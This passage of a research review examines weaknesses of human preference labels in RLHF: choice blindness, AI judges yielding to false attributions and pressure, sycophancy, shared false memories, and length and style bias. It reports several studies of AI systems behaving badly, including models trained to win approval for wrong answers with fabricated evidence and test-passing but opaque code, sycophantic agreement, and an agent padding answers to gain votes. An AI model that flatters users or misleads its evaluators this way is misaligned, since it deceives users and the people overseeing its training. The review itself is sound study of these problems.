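Some participants assumed they had pressed the wrong key, and others thought the swaps were part of the experiment. In the photograph experiment, ten people reported nothing, but eight of them later said they had made up reasons for pictures they knew they had not chosen. So the 42 justifications in Wu's study that fit the swapped answer don't prove that 42 swaps went unnoticed. Some of those participants may also have changed their minds when they saw the other answer again. Paid annotators have another reason to go along with a swap they notice, because questioning the task takes time and might lower their approval rating.

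The overall figure is 65.5%, but it is 83% for photographs and 29% for faces, and nobody has measured it for short texts. People who notice a swap but don't mention it probably don't account for all the failures either. Vogel (2024), in *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, found that people still miss swaps when told to look for them, although Johansson and colleagues had expected most people to spot them under that instruction.

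Annotators who notice the swap and stay silent leave the same record as those who never notice, so Wu considers the distinction immaterial. But it matters for the remedy, because a button marked "this is not what I chose" would help only those who notice.

### Why the 91% is not an error rate

Wu writes that annotators who don't object to a swap produce a "corrupted training signal", but the software in the experiment recorded each choice before it displayed the wrong answer. A reward model trained on the participant's click would learn that the Venus answer won, whatever the participant wrote next. Ordinary labelling platforms also do not swap answers on purpose. The 91% shows how rarely people correct a false record of their choice, but not how many records are false. Wu's separate experiment with deliberately corrupted labels doesn't show that either, because it measures the damage that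 wrong labels do.

The finding does matter for accidental clicks. An annotator who means to click A but clicks B will see B presented as the chosen answer on the next page, as in the experiment. If 5% of clicks are accidental and annotators object as rarely as Wu's participants did, a confirmation page would reduce that rate only to about 4.6%.

People may notice more swaps when someone invites them to make corrections. In *Self-delivered misinformation* (Stille, Norin and Sikström, 2017), 54 volunteers watched a film of a kidnapping and marked how far they agreed with statements about it. The researchers secretly altered three answers per person, then discussed the answers with them. Participants corrected 61% of the alterations, and some apologised for having been careless. The study tested memory for facts face to face, so the rate may not carry over to preference labels. But Wu mentions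 no option to change a choice during the labelling task, and adding a visible one would be an easy improvement.

The same study shows why asking annotators again later is a weak check if they have already accepted a false record. On a second questionnaire, 68% of the accepted altered answers moved in the direction of the alteration, while only 19% of untouched answers changed at all. Part of this gap probably comes from uncertainty, since people are more likely to accept an alteration when they remember the detail poorly, and such answers would be less stable anyway. Still, if a developer had asked these people to confirm their answers, they would often have confirmed the error.

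### The same test on AI judges

A developer might use language models as judges if people are poor at defending their own choices. Wu tested fifteen models on 200 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. After each model chose an answer and explained why, Wu calmly attributed the opposite choice to it and asked it to elaborate.

Nine of the fifteen models accepted the false attribution at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33.0%. Comparing these rates with the much worse human result is unfair, because the model's first reply stayed in the conversation and it could look up its choice, while the human participants had no such record on the page. When Wu limited the first reply to a bare choice without reasons, acceptance rose significantly in four models and fell in one. The largest reported rise was for DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5% to 51.7%.

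Wu also reports that models accepted false attributions more often when their preference was weak. But Wu called a preference weak if it disagreed with the original human label, which does not measure how confident the model was.

Most models changed their choice under open pressure, where Wu named the model's choice correctly, then wrote that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median acceptance rate was 91.4% across thirteen models. Wu left out the other two because a coding error had combined the pressure with a false attribution. Wu's message gave an opinion without an argument, although changing a verdict can be reasonable when two answers are close.

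Such compliance means that human review can make a judge's verdicts less accurate. Suppose a judge is right about 80% of pairs and a human reviewer about 70%, with independent errors. If the reviewer objects whenever they disagree, and the judge switches to the reviewer's choice after 91.4% of objections, about 71% of the final verdicts are right, barely more than the reviewer would get alone. All fifteen models are older than the leading models of late 2026, which may be harder to sway.

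Developers should also be careful about showing an AI judge its own earlier verdicts. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports that a language model tends to stick to an earlier answer when it sees that answer as its own. When the researchers attributed the answer to another model, the tendency disappeared, and the model switched answers 33.2% of the time with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden. An AI judge's written reasons are no firmer evidence than a person's. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers placed a particular choice in a model's conversation history and its later explanations followed that choice, so such explanations don't establish what caused a choice.

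### Which labelling designs are exposed

Wu's participants saw only one answer on the justification page. Wu acknowledges that professional platforms often keep both in view, which should make a wrong record easier to spot. How much choice blindness matters depends on what happens after the click:

| Design | Exposed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One click, with no later step | No | Nobody relies on the annotator to recognise the choice |
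| Written reason after the chosen answer reappears | The reason, but not the label | The annotator may defend whatever is on the page |
| Later review of one's own visible choices | Yes | The recorded choice can shape the new judgement |
| Several stages that build on the first choice | Yes | An unnoticed slip carries over into later stages |
| Repeated comparison with the first choice hidden | No | The annotator has to judge the answers again |
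| Second annotator who cannot see the first label | No | The second annotator has no earlier choice to defend |

In Anthropic's early conversations and in PRISM, the answer or model an annotator preferred determined how the conversation continued. An annotator who selected the wrong one by mistake would go on labelling in a conversation they hadn't meant to have. Their later labels would still record real choices, but a rating of "the answer you chose" would apply to the answer they selected by mistake.

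Repeating a comparison is more informative when annotators can't see their first choice. After the three-day repeat, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models only on pairs where people had called one answer "much better", because slight preferences were too inconsistent.

Developers who want written reasons could ask for them before displaying the recorded choice. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) repeated the face experiment with 30 people. After some choices, they left the photograph face down while an interviewer helped the participant recall, step by step, how they had decided. Participants detected 80% of the swaps after such an interview and 33% without one. These figures include swaps that participants identified only at the end; they immediately detected 32% with the interview and 10% without.

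The interviews lasted 17 to 45 minutes, far too long for routine labelling, and the same person swapped the photographs and asked the questions. It is unknown whether writing a single sentence from memory would bring any of the same benefit. The sentence would at least describe the annotator's own choice, because no other answer would be on the screen to copy. Annotators would probably write it only if required to. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, where justifications were optional, annotators wrote only 112 for 2,520 choices.

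## Misconceptions and shared false memories

In the experiments with swapped choices, the original click recorded what the annotator meant, but a false belief affects the click itself. Suppose a user asks whether reading in the dark will make them go blind. Answer A says it won't, while answer B says it will ruin their eyes over the years. Annotators who grew up with this warning think A is wrong and choose B. Attention checks won't catch them, because they read both answers, and repeating the pair won't help, because they will give the same label again.

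An annotator can also choose B without already believing it. Someone who has never thought about the question may find B's explanation more convincing. Someone who knows B is wrong may still think that a worried user would rather hear agreement. With a reliable source, annotators who believed B or were unsure would learn that it is wrong, but those who reward agreement for its own sake would still choose it.

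### An experiment with 266 misconceptions

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested how crowdworkers handle such cases. Sycophancy here means that a model agrees with a user who needs correcting. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, collected 266 misconceptions. About half came from an existing test of truthfulness and a podcast about health fads. GPT-4 wrote the rest, and one of the researchers checked them.

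In each prompt, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. Crowdworkers chose between an answer that agreed persuasively and one that explained why the user was wrong. Five crowdworkers judged each pair, which gave 1,330 comparisons. Their instructions were simply to choose the better answer and not to look anything up.

The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Because they were not the user, they had no opinion to defend unless they shared the misconception. Sharma and colleagues expected this to make the feedback more reliable. It also meant the experiment mainly measured false belief and persuasion, not a taste for being flattered. The experiment can't separate the first two, because the crowdworkers said only which answer was better, not whether they had already believed the claim. Users may be less impartial about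 their own opinions. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier evidence that users rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality and were more willing to use them again.

The effect of difficulty is less certain than it looks. Sharma and colleagues had no figures for how many people believe each claim, so they ranked the claims by the probability of being true that Claude 2, then Anthropic's current model, gave each one. That probability was below 1% for 76% of the claims. The eight difficulty levels are roughly equal in size, so the probabilities in the first six differ by less than a percentage point.

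The researchers acknowledge that some of their misconceptions may be true. True claims would tend to fall in the hardest level, which contains the claims to which Claude 2 gave the highest probabilities. One claim in that level is that vegan diets can prevent chronic disease, which is at least debatable, so an annotator who sides with the user on it may not be making a mistake.

The agreeing answers were also unusually persuasive. The researchers told a model to deceive people subtly, sampled 4,096 answers and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. They don't describe selecting the corrections this way. The experiment therefore tested how well people resist a skilled attempt to mislead them, which is harder than spotting errors in ordinary answers.

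Sharma and colleagues also scored the answers with Claude 2's reward model, which was trained on human labels for helpfulness. The agreeing answer scored higher than a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right", 95% of the time. That figure may overstate the reward model's bias toward flattery, because the agreeing answer was a full paragraph of argument and the correction gave no reasons. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, though on the hardest claims the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

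In another test, the reward model chose among 4,096 answers from the model instructed to deceive. For the hardest claims, it chose a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. A perfect judge would have had to choose one only about 25% of the time. So for roughly half of these claims, the reward model scored a false answer higher than an available truthful one.

The reward model did better when the researchers added an opening exchange in which the user asked for an accurate answer regardless of the user's own beliefs. Its training labels had not changed, so false beliefs among annotators can't explain all of its sycophancy. Some of the sycophancy depended on what the user appeared to be asking for.

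### Deserved and undeserved agreement

Existing preference data better show how often annotators reward agreement in ordinary work. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as politeness, truthfulness and whether an answer matched the user's beliefs. They then predicted the annotators' choices from these features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. However, no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen. The analysis did not distinguish between agreeing with a user who was right and agreeing with one who was wrong.

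Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study dated 14 October 2026, separate the two. A language model first judged whether each claim in a user's message was valid, invalid, contested or something else, such as unverifiable. It then placed each answer on a seven-step scale of agreeability, from strongly challenging the claim to explicitly endorsing it. The researchers graded examples from HH-RLHF, Community Alignment and Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote between two models' answers:

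| Preferred answer, compared with the other | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| More agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Gap (points) | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Number of pairs | 18,060 | 12,759 | 32,891 |

The gap is the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. It varies a good deal with what the user had claimed:

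| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the claim that annotators generally prefer agreement and so teach models to flatter. Much of the preference for agreeable answers is for answers that agree with users who are right, which is what a developer wants. Invalid moral claims are the clearest exception. On Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on answers to their own messages, the gap in favor of agreeable answers was larger for these claims than for valid claims. In Community Alignment, the gap for invalid moral claims was slightly negative.

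These differences are uncertain because the study doesn't report how many pairs each category had, only that each had more than 100. If a category had 100 pairs and half were ties, the margin of error would be about 13 points. The +23.4 would still be well above zero, but the −2.3 could easily be chance. Community Alignment's annotators also didn't all resist agreement. Among the Americans, the gap on invalid factual claims was +10.1, although the 375 pairs behind it come from only 125 choices.

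The answers that agreed when they shouldn't have are a more direct test. The share of pairs in which only the preferred answer had this fault exceeded the share in which only the other answer had it by 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. These gaps are small partly because both answers, or neither, had the fault in at least 80% of pairs. Leaving those pairs out gives a clearer picture, and the same can be done for answers that wrongly challenged a valid claim:

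| Dataset | Chose the answer that wrongly agreed | Chose the answer that wrongly objected |
|---|---:|---:|
| HH-RLHF | 58% | 41% |
| Chatbot Arena | 55% | 26% |
| Community Alignment | 50% | 39% |

Annotators who knew the facts and cared about them would choose wrongful objections and wrongful agreement each much less than half the time. These annotators tended to reject only the wrongful objections. The results fit well with the view that agreeing is safer when a model can't determine whether a user is right, because annotators penalise only mistaken objections. A figure of 50–58% is too low to suggest that annotators love flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise a related concern that a model may learn to agree in general from cases where agreement was deserved.

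The grader matched the majority verdict of three people on 92% of 299 test examples. In all 24 mismatches, it marked agreement as wrong when the people had accepted it, so some of the "wrong" agreement in the table may have been reasonable. Random grading errors would pull all the percentages towards 50% and hide real preferences. The overall gaps were also positive in all three datasets when two other language models did the grading, but these models often differed from the main grader on individual pairs.

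The study also doesn't control for other differences between answers. An answer that accepts the user's premise may win because it also does what the user asked. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train any models on these labels, so they can't say how much sycophancy the labels would produce.

Sycophancy may also have sources other than human labels. In the same study, putting a short profile of the user before the question raised undeserved agreement by an average of seven percentage points across 14 models, with no further training. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began.

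### The Mandela effect

A false memory is a more specific problem than a misconception. *Visual memory* defines it as reporting a memory of something that did not happen, or remembering the details of an event inaccurately. An annotator who can picture a cartoon character wearing a monocle has less reason to look it up than one who merely believes the character wears one.

Casper and colleagues cite French (2018), *The Mandela Effect and New Memory*, to support their warning about false memories. The Mandela effect takes its name from people who remember Nelson Mandela dying in prison in the 1980s, although he lived until 2013. French's article is a cultural study of the effect as a conspiracy theory and internet phenomenon, not a memory experiment. One of its examples is a blogger who remembered the Berenstain Bears, a series of children's books, as the "Berenstein" Bears and concluded that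 we live in a parallel universe.

Prasad and Bainbridge (2022) provide better evidence in *The Visual Mandela Effect as Evidence for Shared and Specific False Memories*. They showed 100 people three versions of each of 40 well-known logos and characters and asked which was correct. For seven images, people chose one particular wrong version more often than the right one. Random errors would have been spread over both wrong versions.

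Exposure to the same false information doesn't fully explain these errors. Association for Psychological Science's *Visual Memory Distortions Paint a Picture of the Past That Never Was* reports that the researchers collected 100 pictures of each of the seven icons from Google. The familiar error appeared in 28% of the pictures of Waldo, from the *Where's Waldo?* books, but in none of those of the Monopoly Man, who has never worn a monocle. Yet half the participants in one experiment drew him with one. Prasad and Bainbridge suggest that people associate monocles with rich nineteenth-century capitalists. If so, annotators who haven't read the same false claim can still make the same mistake because they share a stereotype.

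Seeing the right answer doesn't reliably stop people from choosing the wrong one soon afterward. Prasad and Bainbridge write in *New study seeks to explain the Mandela Effect* (The Conversation) that people who had seen the correct image still chose the wrong one a few minutes later.

In Transparent Replications' *Report #8* (2024), Handley-Miner and Metskas repeated the first experiment with 389 people. They found that the original analysis had mistakenly used inflated sample sizes. When they corrected this, one of the seven original results, for Waldo, was no longer significant. But all seven results replicated in their own larger sample, and an eighth image, Tom from *Tom and Jerry*, showed the same effect.

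Their test statistics imply the following counts for three of the images:

| Image | Correct version | Most popular wrong version | Other wrong version |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| C-3PO, the *Star Wars* robot | 85 | 274 | 30 |
| Curious George | 110 | 274 | 5 |
| Monopoly Man | 168 | 210 | 11 |

If annotators chose between the first two versions of C-3PO in these proportions, 76% of individual labels would be wrong, and the majority vote of five annotators would be wrong 91% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula would score the wrong version 1.17 higher. Asking annotators how sure they are would do little to identify these cases. Across the 40 images, the link between confidence and accuracy was stronger when the researchers excluded the images that produce false memories, so confidence is a worse guide to accuracy for those images.

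Only eight of the 40 images had this effect, so it is an exception even among famous logos and characters. Participants also had an easier task than annotators in one respect, because the images differed in a single detail and the question was about that detail. An annotator comparing two long descriptions of the Monopoly Man might not notice the monocle, or might notice that one description lacks it and reject that description as incomplete.

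### Memories that spread

False memories can also come from something people have read or heard. *Visual memory* recounts a classic experiment by Loftus and Palmer in which people watched films of car crashes and estimated the cars' speed. The average estimate was 32 miles per hour when the question used the verb "contacted" and 41 when it used "smashed". The stronger verb pushed everyone who got it toward an error in the same direction.

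Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shared memories of event details in the human brain*, examined whether people who read the same misinformation acquire the same false memories. Forty-three participants viewed eight events, each shown in 50 images, and described them from memory. They then read accounts, supposedly from other witnesses, that contained false details, and described the original events again. This time, some included false details they had not mentioned before. The researchers counted 575 cases in which two people had both acquired a false memory of the same detail. They counted 6,787 cases of shared true memories, about twelve times as many, so the misinformation produced shared errors without replacing most of what people had seen.

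Annotators are in a somewhat similar position, since they read many answers that may repeat the same false claim. After seeing it in a dozen answers, they might remember it as something they had always known. This is a guess, because the participants in this study had just viewed the events and then read accounts by apparent witnesses, whereas annotators know that a model wrote the answers.

Letting annotators discuss difficult cases may not help if they share the same error. Arima, Yukihiro and Hattori (2018), in *Measuring shared knowledge with group false memory*, showed students lists of words that were all associated with a word left off the list, such as "television". In a later recognition test, the students wrongly picked the missing words 53% of the time. After a discussion in groups of three or four, they did so 67% of the time, while their recognition of words they had seen barely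 changed (72% before and 73% after).

Part of the increase may come from the task. The groups had to choose a keyword for each list, and the best keywords were the missing words, so the discussion drew attention to them. The study also had no group that took the test twice without a discussion, and retesting alone might have raised the figure. Still, the result is a reason to collect each annotator's labels before the annotators discuss them.

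### How to test for it in preference labels

These memory experiments show that people can share detailed false memories. None of them used preference labels, so they don't show how often such memories determine which answer an annotator prefers.

A direct test could ask annotators to choose between two answers that are identical except for one fact, which is true in one answer and false in the other. The false answer would contain a popular error in some pairs, such as giving the Monopoly Man a monocle, and a rare error in others, such as giving him an eyepatch. If annotators chose the popular error more often, carelessness couldn't easily explain the difference, because a careless reader should miss both kinds. Two weeks before labeling, the same people would take a general knowledge quiz that included these facts among many others, and say whether they remembered each one or were guessing.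 The researchers could then tell whether a wrong label came from a false memory, an ordinary misconception or persuasion by the answer.

Giving a random half of the annotators access to a search engine would show how much checking helps, and the search records would show who checked. Detecting a rise in wrong choices from 20% to 30% would take only about 290 labels of each kind, or somewhat more if each person gives several. Using many different facts would matter more than using many people, because a result based on the Monopoly Man alone might not hold for medicine or history.

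### Search, references and experts

Letting annotators look things up is the obvious remedy. Sharma and colleagues barred theirs from doing so because they wanted to know how well people can supervise a model on unfamiliar subjects. Annotators with a search engine may therefore do better than these results suggest, although the study didn't test this.

Letting annotators search may not be enough, since people look up what they doubt. If 70% of annotators hold a false belief, and a tenth of those who hold it check it and change their minds, 63% are still wrong, and the chance that a majority of five annotators is wrong falls only from 84% to 73%. If everyone has to check, and four in five of those who were wrong find the right answer, 14% remain wrong and the majority is wrong about 2% of the time. A developer could get closer to the second result by having a language model list the facts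 on which two answers conflict, then asking the annotator for a source on each one. In 2023, Claude 2 already gave most of the 266 misconceptions almost no chance of being true, so models should be able to find many such conflicts.

Another option is to give annotators an expert's reference answer. They then don't have to rely on memory, but an error in the reference affects everyone who uses it. Such errors occur even in careful work. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) reports that a Gemini model reviewed the problems and official solutions from the International Physics Olympiad, a famous student competition, and found a few errors. The researchers confirmed the errors and found no sign that anyone had pointed them out before.

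Physics problems of this kind have definite answers, so a mistake in the reference is relatively easy to prove. A mistake in a reference on nutrition or history could go uncorrected for much longer. Annotators therefore need a way to dispute the reference, and someone who knows the subject has to read the disputes.

Experts can also label the pairs themselves. On a question about food that most people get wrong, one food scientist's label is more useful than the labels of any number of ordinary annotators. But experts are expensive, can share the public's misconceptions outside their own field, and may disagree with each other within it, as the three psychiatrists did. It makes sense to use them where a quiz or a sample of checked labels shows that most annotators are wrong.

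None of this helps with annotators who know the truth and still reward agreement. Their instructions have to state whether an answer should correct the user, and the developer has to check that the labels follow that rule. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend sorting preference data by whether the user's claim was valid, then rebalancing it so that the preference for agreement isn't concentrated in cases where the user needed correcting. This requires a person or model to first judge correctly which claims are valid.

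## Confident, long and fluent answers

An annotator who has no opinion about how long cooked rice keeps can look it up, but picking the answer that sounds more knowledgeable is quicker. Since 2023, several experiments have measured how much tone, length and polish influence people when facts are hard to check.

### Assertive answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, changed the tone of answers without telling the annotators. They asked language models for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to advice, and added a hidden instruction to some requests. One told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another told it to be cautious and uncertain. Crowdworkers from Prolific marked the errors in 1,500 answers, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300. These are the results for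 factual errors, leaving out refusals:

| Hidden instruction | Answers in which crowdworkers reported an error | Answers in which researchers found one |
|---|---:|---:|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Even if every error the crowdworkers reported was real, they caught at most about 57% of the errors in cautious answers and 9% of those in assertive ones.

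The researchers' percentages are rough because each row covers only about 50 to 60 answers. Assertive answers may not have contained more errors than cautious ones, which tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims. But there is no sign that assertive answers contained fewer errors, so the drop in reported errors is hard to justify.

The instructions told crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but most can't have looked up much. They earned £0.60 per pair of answers, which typically came to more than £13 an hour. That means most spent under three minutes checking both answers for seven kinds of error.

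In a separate experiment, one group marked errors and another scored the same answers for overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misstatements of the user's material lowered it much less, so a single preference label can easily hide them.

First impressions also affected the error reports. When an answer was written for a different prompt, crowdworkers were more likely to mark it as factually wrong, although they had been told to judge its facts independently of the request. But people who had to look for specific errors before scoring gave overall scores that reflected those errors more closely. This step is easy to add, though it helps only with errors people notice.

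Hosking and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and overall quality. This figure is harder to interpret, because annotators rated how "assertive and persuasive" an answer was, and a good product description should be persuasive.

### Planted errors

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) planted errors in the answers, so they knew which ones were wrong. GPT-4 wrote 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 everyday questions, and the researchers edited them where necessary. The versions differed in length (about 50 or 100 words), factual errors and quality of English. Some errors were absurd, such as the advice in one answer to manage stress with ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

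The study used 377 crowdworkers from Mechanical Turk and 20 "experts", who had master's degrees from English-speaking countries but were not specialists in the subjects. GPT-4 also judged the answers. The published ratings imply these chances of preferring one version to another, with a tie counting as half:

| Preference | Crowdworkers | Graduates | GPT-4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Long correct answer over long answer with major errors | 59% | 83% | 97% |
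| Long correct answer over short correct answer | 67% | 68% | 90% |
| Long answer with major errors over short correct answer | 58% | 31% | 21% |

Doubling the length affected the crowdworkers' choices more than removing several major errors did. Random clicking can't explain this, because it would move both figures towards 50% without changing which was larger. The graduates did much better, though their ratings come from only about 33 comparisons per version.

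An annotator can reasonably prefer the longer of two correct answers, since 100 words of advice on stress may well be more useful than 50. It is harder to justify preferring a long answer with major errors to a short correct one.

Wu and Aji then asked GPT-4 and the crowdworkers to judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. GPT-4 became better at penalising factual errors, but the crowdworkers did not improve significantly. Coyne's proposal to ask a separate question about each quality may therefore do little to improve judgements of accuracy unless the annotators also check the facts.

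### Training a model on what convinces people

If annotators accept wrong answers that sound right, training could produce more such answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge answers that two small models gave before and after reinforcement learning. One model answered questions about stories of around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice between two options. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer. The other model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to test each one.

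| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stories, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points across the three set-ups, while correctness barely improved. The evaluators tried at least as hard after training as before. They earned more for correct judgements, used the full three minutes on the stories before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained story model produced more convincing made-up evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests evaluators tended to write.

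Training can teach a model to win approval for wrong answers even when its developers want correct ones, because the reward measures approval. Suppose a model is right half the time, and people accept 90% of its right answers and 45% of its wrong ones. Its approval rate is 67.5%. If it becomes right 75% of the time, approval rises to about 79%. If it instead stays right half the time but gets people to accept 70% of its wrong answers, approval rises to 80%. The two gains are nearly equal, so training favours whichever change is easier to learn.

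In this experiment, the story model had almost no way to learn to answer correctly. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, found that the code cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models were not given the stories, so they could only reward arguments that sounded right.

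When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. With the newer model but the cuts restored, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluation. They found that about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task were cut off.

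Wen and colleagues replied that the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators can't check everything either. That fairly describes hurried annotators, but it doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the model. The study is good evidence that people accept more wrong answers from a model trained to sound convincing, but weak evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such a model, because a developer would normally give the model the material it needs.

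The models are also old and small. A later study, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), reports that RLHF raised both evaluators' ratings and the amount of misleading language, including weasel words and unverified claims.

### Beliefs about what a model can do

Annotators may also judge a model's behaviour by what they already think of its abilities. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tested this with videos of a simulated self-driving car rather than language model answers. They argue that people judge an action partly by what they expect to happen next. For example, a short route along a cliff suits a skilled driver but is dangerous for a clumsy one.

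Participants chose between fast and cautious driving in 15 pairs of clips. Beforehand, one group watched a video of the car driving well, another watched it crash, and a third watched no video. The crash group preferred cautious driving more than the good-driving group did ($p = 0.015$). The effect was small. A randomly chosen person from the crash group was more cautious than one from the good-driving group about 66% of the time, counting ties as half. Neither group differed significantly from the third, although each group had only 46 people.

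Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling annotators about an agent's limitations. In their computer simulations, accurate beliefs usually led to the best training results. But when the agent made random moves 10% of the time, labels based on an assumption of perfect skill worked better than labels based on the true error rate.

For language models, such beliefs probably matter most when annotators judge an unfinished task. An annotator who trusts a coding assistant may want it to edit files straight away, while one who has seen it delete a folder may prefer it to ask first. The driving study did not test whether people who trust a model check its facts less carefully.

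### When a longer answer is better

In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare two anonymous models. They found that extra length helped short answers much more than long ones. Among answers shorter than the median of 691 tokens, being one standard deviation longer was associated with 45% higher odds of winning, or a win rate of about 59% in an otherwise even contest. Among longer answers, the odds were only 6% higher, or a win rate of about 51%. This would make sense if short answers often leave out something useful and long ones usually don't.

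In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same base model, and people at a research conference and online voted between the chatbots' answers. The longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. Each agent then received the votes on its own chatbot and had three more days to improve it.

The chatbot with the lowest rating, trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had a median answer length of 61 tokens. In the next round its median was 508 tokens, and its rating rose sharply. But length wasn't the only factor, because the median for the chatbot trained by GPT-6 Astra fell from 519 tokens to 305 without the chatbot doing worse against the reference model, and another chatbot gained 98 points while its answers stayed about the same length.

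One agent nevertheless concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes and encouraged its chatbot to write more. A reward model could similarly learn to favor length from preference labels. If thorough answers are often long, padded answers will receive some of the reward meant for thoroughness.

Experts also tend to choose longer answers. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,571 preferences from clinicians, who asked their own medical questions and compared answers from 12 models. The preferred answers had a median of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804 for the others. Once the researchers controlled for formatting and which model wrote each answer, length no longer had a clear effect, but bold text and lists did.

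Clinicians gave written reasons for 153 of their choices. About a third mentioned depth and detail, and about a fifth mentioned accuracy. The clinicians may have cared just as much about accuracy, because someone comparing two accurate answers has no reason to mention it.

### Statistical control for style

Style control estimates how people would have voted if the two answers had looked alike. Suppose models X and Y meet in 1,000 comparisons. In 800 of them, X's answer is twice as long as Y's, and X wins 560 (70%). In the other 200, the answers are equally long, and X wins 100 (50%). X wins 66% overall, so the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula scores it ln(66/34), or 0.66, higher than Y. Style control adds a term for length:

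$$P(\text{X wins}) = \sigma(\beta_X - \beta_Y + \gamma\Delta)$$

Here $\beta_X$ and $\beta_Y$ are the models' adjusted scores, Δ is the difference in length, and γ is the effect of length on votes. If Δ is 1 when X's answer is twice as long and 0 when the lengths are equal, the equal-length comparisons give X and Y the same adjusted score, and the others give γ = ln(70/30) ≈ 0.85. The formula therefore attributes X's entire lead to length.

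It would do the same if X wrote longer answers only when a question needed an extra step that Y left out. The adjustment would then remove a real difference in quality.

Real rankings use the same method with several features at once, such as headings, lists and bold text. Based on the ordinary ratings in the first round of *RSI Arena*, Nvidia's own chatbot would beat the one trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in about 90% of votes. After style control, the figure was 77%, so the short answers explained only part of the gap.

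Adjusting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of 116 models on Compar:IA by at least ten places. Zilinskas and colleagues checked whether this brought the ranking closer to models' abilities as measured by other tests. The unadjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with a broad index of capabilities, compared with 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after the full adjustment. The difference between 0.72 and 0.70 could easily be chance, but there is no sign that adjusting helped. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both the unadjusted and adjusted rankings.

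A developer could add a similar term when training a reward model, then leave it out when scoring new answers. This would reduce the reward for padding, but possibly also for completeness.

### Style as part of a good answer

Defenders of these preferences can fairly say that users want well-presented answers. A numbered list makes a recipe easier to follow, and bold text helps a reader find the dose in a long reply about medicine. The French votes give this view some support, since bold text was associated with winning in explanations, summaries and advice, but not in translations, where it rarely serves a purpose.

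Some voters may still be judging by appearance alone. An answer with more bold text had 16% higher odds of winning when people voted after one question, but only 3% higher odds when they had continued the conversation. Perhaps people who read more pay less attention to formatting. But Zilinskas and colleagues did not control who continued, so those who did may instead have had different questions and tastes.

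Unlike layout, a confident tone signals how far to trust an answer. That signal is useful if confident answers are more often right, but in Hosking and colleagues' sample they were not. Annotators who reward confidence regardless of accuracy may teach a model to leave out warnings that users need. Developers can reasonably follow users' tastes on how much bold text to use, but they should check confident claims against the facts.

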